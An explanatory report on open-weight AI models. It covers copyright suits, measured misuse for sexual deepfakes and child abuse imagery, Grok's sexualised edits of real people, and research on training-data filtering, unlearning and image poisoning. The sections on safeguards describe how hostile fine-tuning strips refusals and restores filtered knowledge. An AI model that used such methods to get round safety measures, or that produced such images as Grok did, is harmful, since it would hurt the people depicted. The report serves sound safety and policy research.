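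None of the organisations that Hendrix names works mainly on AI safety. The closest is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which filed a brief without declaring a side. One of its fellows had joined the voice actors' letter in favour of SB 1047. Hendrix names only some of the groups behind the 56 briefs, so a safety organisation may have filed one.

Safety advocates have little reason to take part in these cases. A ruling that weights contain illegal copies could restrict open release more than SB 1047 would have, but it would restrict models based on what they had memorised rather than how dangerous they were. It might stop a company from publishing an image generator that had memorised a hundred famous pictures, but still let it publish a model that could write software exploits, as long as that model couldn't reproduce anyone's work.

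Creators have also sued developers of both open and closed models. *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) counted 51 American cases in October 2025. A car-photography company has sued Stability AI and Runway, and music publishers are suing Anthropic. The largest payment to creators so far is the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books from Anthropic, whose models are closed. A judge has since given the settlement final approval, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

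Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, reports that Getty agreed in June to let OpenAI, a closed-model company, display its pictures. Getty made this deal while pursuing Stability AI.

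## Measurements of how open image, video and voice models are misused

Copyright cases depend on what a model contains or what it learned from, but performers and child-safety groups worry more about what people make with it, above all sexual fakes of real people. On one busy forum, people appear to have used open-weight models to make most of the fakes that researchers could trace to a source. But many of the best-documented cases of voice cloning involve closed services, and in early 2026 the closed model Grok produced far more sexualised pictures than researchers found on that forum.

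### Downloadable models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times in about two years. Four in five were adapters. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Film and television performers were the subjects of 46 and musicians of 25, and these 71 models received about 1 million of the top hundred's 1.4 million downloads. SAG-AFTRA and the record companies, which back the NO FAKES Act, therefore represent the people these models copy most.

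Some of the other targets were not very famous, including one person tagged as a celebrity who had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the uploaders had shared only one.

The three Oxford researchers then examined more closely 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer image model from Black Forest Labs, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Judging by the models' names and descriptions, they found 2,083 that depicted identifiable people, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. Civitai hosted all but 197 of the 2,083.

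These figures count tools and don't show how often people used them for abuse. A fan might use an adapter of an actor to make a harmless picture of her, and one download could lead to no pictures or to thousands. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. Makers had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude" or "nsfw", but they had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells closed image models, though the counts came from the sites' own public data.

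### Sexual deepfakes on 4chan

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 49,874 images and videos posted between 27 January and 8 March 2026 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask strangers for sexual deepfakes. They used software to sort the images and identified 15,902 as sexual deepfakes. They also counted all 8,203 videos, because more than 98 per cent of a sample of 200 were AI-made sexual content, which brought the total to 24,105.

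The researchers estimated which models people had used by running the files through a commercial detector from Hive, which ranks the most likely sources of an AI-made picture. The percentages here therefore depend on the detector's accuracy. It attributed 42.4 per cent of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion models and 15.3 per cent to Flux. It attributed 66.5 per cent of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Stable Diffusion figure excludes 2,363 altered photographs, because the detector can't reliably identify what someone used to alter part of a real picture. With those photographs counted in the total, Stable Diffusion and Wan still account for about 11,200 of the 24,105 items, or 46 per cent.

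Private individuals were the targets of 55.8 per cent of the fakes, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. Cui and colleagues interpret this as a shift from celebrities to people the users know. But some of the difference must come from the choice of site, because the earlier research covered MrDeepFakes, which allowed only fakes of celebrities. The requests are better evidence of what users want, and about three-quarters of the 16,876 requests were for fakes of private people.

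Sixty-one named users posted about a fifth of all the fakes, and some of them advertised paid work elsewhere.

The study covered one board for 41 days, so it can't represent all sexual deepfakes. People refused by closed services probably go to boards like this one, which would overstate the role of open models. The study also missed private chat groups and commercial "nudify" websites, and some of those sites run open models, which would understate that role.

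### Video models and company choices

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct criticism of the companies behind these models. The researchers, who included Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, picked ten families of open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face. They searched for these models on Civitai, on a site that archives its models, and on six Reddit forums, three of them sexual. They compared each model's share of the sexual results with its share of the ordinary ones.

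| Where they searched | Wan's share of ordinary results | Wan's share of sexual results |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 15.8% | 40.1% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% | 94.1% |

On Reddit, Wan was two and a half times as prominent in sexual forums as in ordinary ones. On Civitai, by contrast, people used Wan to make nearly all the videos, sexual or not, so its share of the sexual ones mostly reflects its popularity. A Reddit search also counts complaints about Wan the same as posts that share videos. Kamachee and colleagues counted sexual content of every kind, assuming that a model popular for legal pornography is also popular for sexual fakes of people who never consented.

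They also compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai. Stability AI had filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for version 2, but apparently not for versions 1 and XL. The last column below follows from their ratios.

| Version | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per ordinary model | Ordinary models, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | 76,000 |
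| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 | 900 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 28,000 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 happened mostly because people made few models of any kind from version 2, so it overstates the effect of filtering. The share of sexual models fell by much less. Users complained that version 2 was bad at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. It therefore gave both performers and painters some relief, until users went back to version 1 and later moved to XL.

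### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected child sexual abuse images among the links in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel compared the linked pictures with fingerprints of known abuse images and had child-protection organisations confirm the matches, so the researchers did not need to view the pictures. LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it published a version without 2,236 links that matched lists from Stanford, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

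Cleaning a list of links doesn't change a model already trained on the pictures. Runway removed its official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the same month, but others had reposted it. In early 2025, Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million downloads a month of the model on the same site. Nobody has measured how much a few thousand pictures among billions affected what the model can produce.

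LAION's collection process took in photographs of abused children the same way it took in illustrators' portfolios, without anyone checking where a picture came from or whether the person in it had agreed. A duty to check would have served both groups. But Thiel could examine the dataset only because LAION had published it. Companies that keep their training data secret may have had the same problem without outsiders knowing.

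### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs Europe's largest hotline for finding and removing child sexual abuse images. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The IWF put 65 per cent of these videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of the criminal videos not made with AI.

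The latest count, reported in Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), is 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The count excludes videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026).

The increase is alarming, but the earlier figures show that a single year's change can mislead. If the 2025 total was 14 per cent above the 2024 total, and nearly all the 2024 material consisted of still images, the number of still images fell by roughly a third in 2025 before rising again. A hotline can also count only what its analysts and the public find. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) adds that AI-made material is still a comparatively small part of all the abuse imagery the foundation handles.

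Children's own reports avoid some of these problems. In the first half of 2026, British children sent the Report Remove service 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

These totals are good evidence that the harm is growing, but none of them separates open models from closed ones, so they are weak evidence of what caused the growth.

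### Voices

Researchers know much less about cloned voices. A fraudulent phone call usually leaves no recording, and the victim rarely learns what software the caller used or whether the voice was cloned. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2024, but the Federal Trade Commission's total doesn't show how many of them used a cloned voice. In 2023 McAfee, which sells protection against scams, surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries. One in ten said they had personally received a cloned-voice scam, though they could only guess whether a voice was real.

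There is better evidence that voice cloning works. In 2025 Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported that listeners thought a clone and a real recording were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They made the clones with ElevenLabs, a closed service.

Several of the best-known cases involving performers also involve closed services. In January 2023, soon after ElevenLabs opened a trial version, 4chan users generated an imitation of the actor Emma Watson's voice reading from *Mein Kampf*. The company responded by limiting cloning to paying customers. In 2024 the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, another closed service. They say it sold clones of their voices made from recordings they had supplied for other purposes. A judge let part of their case proceed in 2025.

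Musicians have had more trouble with open tools. By 2023, members of AI Hub, a large group on the chat service Discord, were sharing small downloadable models that imitated particular singers. The RIAA, the record labels' trade association, got a subpoena requiring Discord to identify some of those members.

In August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open voice model that can turn a script into a long conversation between several speakers and imitate a voice from a short sample. It withdrew the code in September, saying it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft didn't say what those people had done or how many there were, so the withdrawal shows that it considered the misuse serious enough to act on, but not how bad the misuse was. The licence let anyone redistribute the software, and users soon reposted it.

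Keeping a voice model closed protects people only if the company checks its customers. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, examined six commercial voice cloning services in March 2025. Four (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) let its testers clone a voice from a public recording without any technical check that the speaker had agreed. At most, they asked the customer to tick a box. Descript and Resemble AI made it harder, for instance by asking for a recorded statement of consent. The first four services therefore gave audiobook narrators little more protection than an open model would, though the companies could close a customer's account afterwards.

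Closed services may be overrepresented among the known cases of misuse. A company can often trace a clip to one of its customers, as ElevenLabs did after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, but a clip that someone made with an open model on their own computer may never be traced to any tool.

### Grok

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, would edit photographs of real people to undress or sexualise them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Kamachee and colleagues cite a researcher's count of 7,751 in one hour.

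That is more than a hundred times the number of fakes that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan in 41 days. The two figures measure different things, because the Center included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, while the 4chan study counted only sexually explicit ones. But Grok's total would be very large on almost any definition. Kamachee and colleagues had searched Reddit for Grok's video generator that November and found it less prominent in sexual forums than in ordinary ones, so this kind of search did not predict the fakes Grok produced a few weeks later.

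People using Grok needed only an account on a site they already used, not a graphics card or an adapter. xAI had chosen to allow more sexual content than its competitors, and keeping the weights closed did not prevent the abuse while the company permitted it. But closed weights did make it possible to respond quickly. In January, after protests from several governments, X restricted the feature to paying customers and then said it would block such edits of real people for everyone. Reporters still found ways around the block, but Alibaba could not have attempted similar restrictions on the copies of Wan on other people's computers.

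### Shares of abuse and added abuse

A model's share of the observed abuse does not show how much abuse its release added. Suppose a forum contains 1,000 fakes, and people made 600 of them, or 60 per cent, with one open model. Without that model, they might have used another open model, a closed service with weak safeguards or ordinary photo-editing software. If 550 of the 600 would have appeared anyway, the release added 50. If the alternatives were so difficult or expensive that nearly everyone would have given up, it added almost 600.

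A model's small share of fakes can also be misleading. A community may form around the first open model good enough to make convincing fakes, learn the necessary skills on it, and then switch to a better model. The first model's share of this year's fakes would then be close to zero, even though many of those fakes might not exist without it.

To estimate what Kapoor and colleagues call marginal risk, researchers need to know what people do when a tool appears or disappears. The number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 that December. The release probably added to the total, which would not have jumped if people had only switched from Stable Diffusion to Flux. But the site was growing anyway, and these figures again count tools rather than their use. When Stable Diffusion 2 came out, however, many users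 stayed with version 1, so a developer's restraint achieves less when an earlier, unrestricted model of similar quality is still available.

The strongest evidence that open weights added harm is that no provider can refuse the requests of a person who runs a model at home, and that thousands of people took the trouble to make adapters that imitate women's likenesses without their consent. Misuse of Grok, a hosted service, is the strongest evidence that open weights don't account for all of the harm. Both suggest that the amount of abuse depends heavily on how easily an unskilled user can get a result.

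### Civitai's rules and their effects

Until 2025, the hosting site Civitai allowed models of real people but banned sexual depictions of them. Hawkins and colleagues noted that a maker could comply by posting innocent sample pictures beside an adapter that others would use to make sexual ones. The site also let users offer payment for custom models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) describes a notice on some requests for real people's likenesses, in which Civitai asked for non-sexual and non-commercial use only and explained how the person depicted could request removal. An actor could follow those instructions only after discovering that the request existed.

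Hugging Face had a stricter rule that banned content published without the consent of the people it represents, but the company mostly waited for complaints. Hawkins and colleagues still found 197 models of real people on the site.

Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025 and banned all models of real people in May. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the ban to new regulation and pressure from payment companies. A card processor cut the site off that month. Payment companies thus helped bring about a broader removal within weeks than the NO FAKES Act would require, since the bill would make each actor complain about each file. But no court reviewed the companies' decision, and a card company could press a site just as hard to remove lawful adult art or political satire.

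Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosting sites for image models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. They found 23,947, counting copies and versions separately. On 24 April, the day after Civitai's first change, a large number of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. The number of new models of this kind on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The researchers also found 997 models that Civitai had removed but people could still reach through the archive.

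About three-quarters of the models in the study offered sexual content of some kind, most of it not of real people, and 38 per cent copied characters or other intellectual property. Only 935 offered the likeness of a real person. The figures of 451 and 446 are therefore weak evidence about deepfakes, and they don't show that the ban on real people failed. Hawkins and colleagues had found more than 34,000 celebrity models on Civitai alone at the end of 2024, so 935 across eight sites suggests that openly advertised ones became much rarer. The two teams' different search methods could explain part of the gap.

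Users organised an effort to save more than 5,000 of the banned models, about one in seven of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face left some online for nearly five months after people asked for their removal. Almost all the sexual models that 4chan users linked to in early 2026 came through a single archive, and 63 per cent of the models shared there had been deleted from their original site at least once.

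Committed users could therefore still get what they wanted. The ban may have put off casual users, but nobody appears to have counted the fakes made before and after it. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles matter, citing research on piracy that includes a finding that sales of legal copies rise by 11 to 14 per cent when search engines remove links to pirated ones. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up sooner than a determined adult.

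### Agreement about the harm, but not about a ban

Sexual deepfakes unite people who disagree about much else because the victims are identifiable and almost nobody defends the practice. A child-safety group can oppose them without taking a position on fair use. Safety researchers such as Casper see them as an early, measurable example of what happens when users can remove a model's safeguards.

The groups also want some of the same things. The Internet Watch Foundation has asked the British government to make companies evaluate and safeguard their models before release, much as SB 1047 would have required for very expensive models. In a poll published with the foundation's 2025 figures, 78 per cent of 2,204 British adults agreed that companies should have to test products for AI-related harms before release. An Arkansas law of April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer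 of an image generator used to make illegal deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

Britain has gone furthest in restricting tools built for abuse. In February 2025 the government introduced an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator intended to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence applies even to someone who downloads such a model and never shares it, whom the NO FAKES Act would not cover. Legislators could ban possession because such a model, unlike a general image model, has no legitimate use.

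These data concern image, video and voice models, and a harm that many people commit, one victim at a time. They don't measure biological or cyber risk. The number of fakes on 4chan doesn't show whether one person could make a virus with a language model's help, or how many criminals will attack companies with GLM-5.3. AI safety advocates who want to keep language models closed need other evidence, and openness advocates can't use a successful clean-up of Civitai to show that language models are safe to publish.

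Kamachee and colleagues oppose a ban on open weights, even as a response to sexual deepfakes. Besides the familiar arguments about power and safety research, they say that powerful open models are probably inevitable, and that developers and hosting sites could substantially reduce the harm without a ban. They also note that making consensual adult images requires nearly the same abilities as making abusive ones, so prohibiting those abilities would restrict lawful expression too. They want developers to choose training data more carefully, make harmful abilities harder to restore, test how a model behaves after hostile fine-tuning, and release it in stages.

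The researchers' case depends on companies taking these precautions, but few seem to. Of the ten video models they studied, five had licences that prohibited sexual images of people who had not consented. No developer reported testing whether fine-tuning would enable its model to produce sexual content. The researchers wrote to all ten developers to ask what precautions they had taken, and received one brief reply.

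## Experiments on safeguards that could survive release

A developer following the precautions Kamachee and colleagues recommend would get the most lasting protection from choosing its training data carefully, because users can undo most safeguards added later. Leaving dangerous biology out of the data makes a released language model harder to misuse, and training on openly licensed text addresses much of the creators' complaint about consent. Neither measure prevents someone from training a released image model to reproduce an actor's face.

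### Before training and after it

Users could remove Stable Diffusion's filter because it was a separate program that checked finished pictures. DALL·E and Midjourney use similar filters, according to *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026), but users can't switch those off because they run on the companies' computers.

Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests changes how it answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a little further training can remove the refusals. Researchers have described the change as a thin "wrapper" around the model's abilities. Unlearning methods try to erase the knowledge itself from a finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even the best of these methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. In each step, the attacker shows the model a small batch of examples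 and adjusts its weights once.

If the developer removes the material before training, the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the missing knowledge, which takes computing power and suitable data. The strength of this safeguard therefore depends partly on how hard that data is to find.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biology. They removed text on subjects such as modifying viruses, most of it harmless but close to what someone would need to make a weapon. The idea came from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, which publishes open models itself. The other researchers came from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

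They listed about 6,000 terms that are common in such papers and rare elsewhere. Software flagged every document containing at least two of them, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In a less strict version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents for the final stage and kept the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute. The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, so that the filtered and unfiltered models differed only in their data.

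The researchers tested the models with a multiple-choice exam on weapons-related biology. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone. The filtered models scored close to chance on the hardest version of the exam. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading, although *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's shorter account on its blog, mentions a slight loss of general knowledge with the strictest filter. The general tests left out virology because it overlaps with what the filter removed, so they don't show how much less useful the filtered models would be to a vaccine researcher.

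Next, the researchers simulated an attack by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific papers, including the kind that the exam questions came from. The filtered models improved but remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. For comparison, the researchers had protected an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous subjects. A small amount of retraining restored that model's full knowledge. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles broke the protection, but it taught the filtered models no dangerous biology.

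Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 new questions and gave each one to the models with a summary of the paper that contained the answer. The filtered models then did almost as well as the unfiltered one, so a user could get around the filter by connecting the model to a good search engine. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a person could also read the search results without the model. That is a fair point if the person only needs facts, but less so if they are a beginner and a capable model can explain a difficult paper to them. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

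Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Other researchers who filtered out toxic language found that their models were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. They did not test hacking, the ability that caused the alarm over GLM-5.3. Hacking would probably be harder to filter out, because writing an exploit draws on ordinary programming skill, which nearly every developer wants its model to have.

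### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The exam and the collection of papers behind it cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the Deep Ignorance retraining runs would cost about $50 in rented computing power. They also tested filtering on protein models, for which the removed data is easy to get. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers left viral proteins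 out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for $47 to $79, even in the largest model. The researchers concluded that the safeguard was moderately effective but not durable against someone with the data.

Two other teams looked for stronger versions of the method, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. If a travel article described a tourist's malaria treatment, for instance, the model could still learn from the rest of the article. One of their filtered models described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Their largest model had 1.8 billion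 weights, and a model trained on unfiltered text would have needed only 1/7,000 of the computing to reach the same poor grasp of medical writing. When whole documents were removed instead, it would have needed about 1/30. Undoing the removal of words and phrases took 13 times as much retraining text as undoing a leading unlearning method.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had filtered out, which made the model worse at predicting those documents. The resulting model, which had about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model trained with filtering alone. It also lost some knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

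A twentyfold improvement is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is less text than twenty novels, and a single data-centre chip could train a model of that size on it in minutes. Encouragingly, the amount of training needed to undo the filtering rose with model size in both this experiment and the protein one. But the largest models tested were far smaller than GLM-5.3, and nobody knows whether the trend continues to that size. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

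### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI tried filtering an image model's training data three years before Deep Ignorance. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, it discarded every picture that LAION's software rated as having more than a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew people badly. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, which loosened the safeguard. It had made 2.1 by fine-tuning 2.0 with the threshold raised to 98 per cent, which any user could also have done.

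Version 2.0 was also worse at imitating named artists. Many users assumed that Stability AI had removed the artists' work, but its chief executive said it had not. The company had replaced OpenAI's CLIP, the part of the model that interprets prompts, with a similar model trained on LAION's data. The new model linked fewer artists' names to their styles. The change did not address the company's use of Greg Rutkowski's pictures. It gave him some protection from people who typed his name into prompts, but the adapter that copied his style soon undid that.

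Many users stayed with version 1, which they could not have done if a closed service had retired it. Users could likewise pass over a language model filtered for biology if an equally capable unfiltered model were already online.

### Why filtering works less well for images

Image models can combine things they learned separately. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but no picture showing both. The model could still draw blond people in glasses. This matters most for child sexual abuse imagery, because a model might produce it without having seen any. Child-safety groups have therefore recommended keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual material. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations.

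Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested that recommendation with a harmless substitute for the illegal images. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94 per cent of the pictures of children, so millions would remain in a dataset of billions. They concluded that filtering gave closed models limited protection and open models none, since further training could restore what even a perfect filter had removed. Filtering also made the models less useful; they had trouble drawing playgrounds, for example.

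Developers can't easily find out whether such a filter works against abuse images because, as Kale and colleagues explain, American law forbids them to generate such images even as a test. The researchers propose giving vetted institutions a secure way to do the testing.

The results for images look much worse than those for biology, probably in part because the data needed to undo the safeguards is easier to find. Restoring dangerous biological knowledge requires a specialised collection of papers, while copying an actor requires only a few photographs, which are all over the internet. However thoroughly a developer filtered an actor's face out of a model, an adapter trained on those photographs could put it back.

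### Models trained on openly licensed work

The Deep Ignorance models were trained on ordinary web pages without the writers' agreement, so a novelist would object to the filtered models as much as to the unfiltered one. EleutherAI and its partners addressed this objection separately with a dataset called the Common Pile. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes how they assembled it from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents, computer code, old books and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They accepted only work in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, which ruled out licences that forbid commercial use.

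Checking the licences was slow. People often repost others' writing under a licence they had no right to grant, so the researchers left out several large collections whose labels they didn't trust. For web pages, they checked the thousand largest sites by hand. They also excluded text written by AI models, because nobody has settled whether a company can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

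The researchers trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, on a cleaned-up version of the collection. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, beat similar models trained on unlicensed text in more than half of the tests. It did particularly well on programming and academic subjects but was weaker on everyday situations, probably because few people openly license blogs about their hobbies. For the second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. It was competitive with Llama 2, which was already two years old. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of about the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

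Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02* by training identical models on different collections. Each model had 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Training data | Average over 11 tests | Average without the two tests that favour exam-style data |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages, whatever their licence) | 57% | 64% |
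| MixtureVitae (mostly permissively licensed, with much AI-written text) | 56% | 59% |
| Comma (openly licensed text by people) | 50% | Not reported |

MixtureVitae nearly closes the gap, but partly by using the kind of AI-written text that Kandpal and colleagues excluded. A novelist could object that her work has returned to the training data through another model's output.

Even the Common Pile answers the consent complaint only in part. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that someone who chose an open licence may not have had AI training in mind. Many such licences also require users to credit the author, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer to the texts that shaped it. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the old books. Creators also earn nothing from this method, whereas SAG-AFTRA and the Authors Guild want licences that provide an income.

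Researchers trained CommonCanvas, a 2023 family of image models, in a similar way, using about 70 million pictures under Creative Commons licences. People who compared its largest version with Stable Diffusion 2 rated their quality as similar. Most of the pictures lacked useful captions, so the researchers generated captions with another model, which had been trained partly on LAION's data.

Training on licensed data does nothing to prevent misuse, and researchers have even used the Common Pile to undo safeguards. Rathi and Radford, and later Glarou and Jaggi, attacked their own filtered models by using medical papers from the Common Pile to teach the models what they had missed in training. The papers' open licences make them acceptable as training data but also convenient for an attacker to use.

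### Glaze, Nightshade and VOID

Artists can also try to protect their pictures themselves. Glaze, the free tool from the University of Chicago, exploits the way an image model first compresses a picture into a list of numbers. If x is the picture and E is the program that compresses it, Glaze looks for a change δ that makes E(x + δ) as close as possible to the numbers for a picture in a different style, while keeping δ small enough that people hardly notice it. A model trained on the altered version of a realistic charcoal portrait might then associate the artist's name with abstract painting.

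The same team's Nightshade, released in January 2024, alters pictures so that AI models trained on them learn to misidentify what they show. A model trained on enough altered pictures of cows might draw handbags when someone asks for a cow. In the developers' tests, fewer than a hundred altered pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's response to one prompt. While Glaze addresses the complaint about copied styles, Nightshade is meant to discourage training without consent by making unlicensed pictures so risky to use that companies would prefer to buy licences.

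Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *VOID* that tools like Glaze often leave enough of the original picture for the model to recover it. Their own tool alters a picture to amplify the slight randomness involved in compressing it until the picture loses its structure, rather than steering the model towards another style. The alterations also weaken the influence of the user's prompt, so an attempted copy ends up as meaningless noise.

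Researchers compared VOID with 24 existing defences on five sets of pictures, using ten methods of copying a person, object or style. Some methods trained an adapter, and others edited a single photograph. The results were scored on a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, where a higher number means a worse copy. VOID averaged 365, and the best earlier defence averaged 113. Because this measure compares whole sets of pictures, it is only indirect evidence of whether a viewer would still recognise an actor. The protected pictures scored 0.89 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. Determined people can defeat this kind of protection.

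These tools work against closed models as well as open ones, since both may learn from the same website. However, the artist has to alter every picture before posting it. An illustrator can do that with her own portfolio, but an actor can't alter all the films, press photographs and fans' snapshots in which she appears.

### Checking consent when someone uses a model

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI propose a software agent that would give creators more control. Before a model produced anything based on a singer's work, the agent would compare the user's request with terms the singer had set. She might allow her voice in a lullaby for a child but not in an advertisement. If she had set no terms, the agent would refuse the request. The researchers developed the idea for music, where several singers, a songwriter and a producer can all hold rights in a single track.

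This handles style and likeness better than any choice of training data, because creators can decide which uses to allow. But it depends on a company running the check, and someone with a copy of the weights could skip it.

### What each measure answers and costs

| Measure | Complaint it answers | Works with open weights? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous text out of training | Misuse that depends on specialised knowledge | Yes, until someone supplies the missing text | Less help for legitimate specialists; training again if the filter was wrong |
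| Leaving sexual pictures or children out of training | Sexual abuse imagery | Barely, because users can retrain the model | Poorer pictures of people; users who prefer an older model |
| Training only on openly licensed work | Most training without consent | Yes | Less data, weaker everyday knowledge and no payment |
| Altering artworks before posting them | Copying of a style or face | Yes, for new pictures | The artist's time and slight damage to the picture |
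| Checking consent at the time of use | Copying of a style, face or voice | No | A closed service that creators have to trust |

A developer could combine the first and third measures by applying the Deep Ignorance filter to the Common Pile. This would meet part of each group's complaint and still let the developer publish the weights. But it would shrink a collection that was already too small to train on 2 trillion tokens without heavy repetition. It would also remove the most text from the scientific papers, which probably account for much of Comma's strength in academic subjects.
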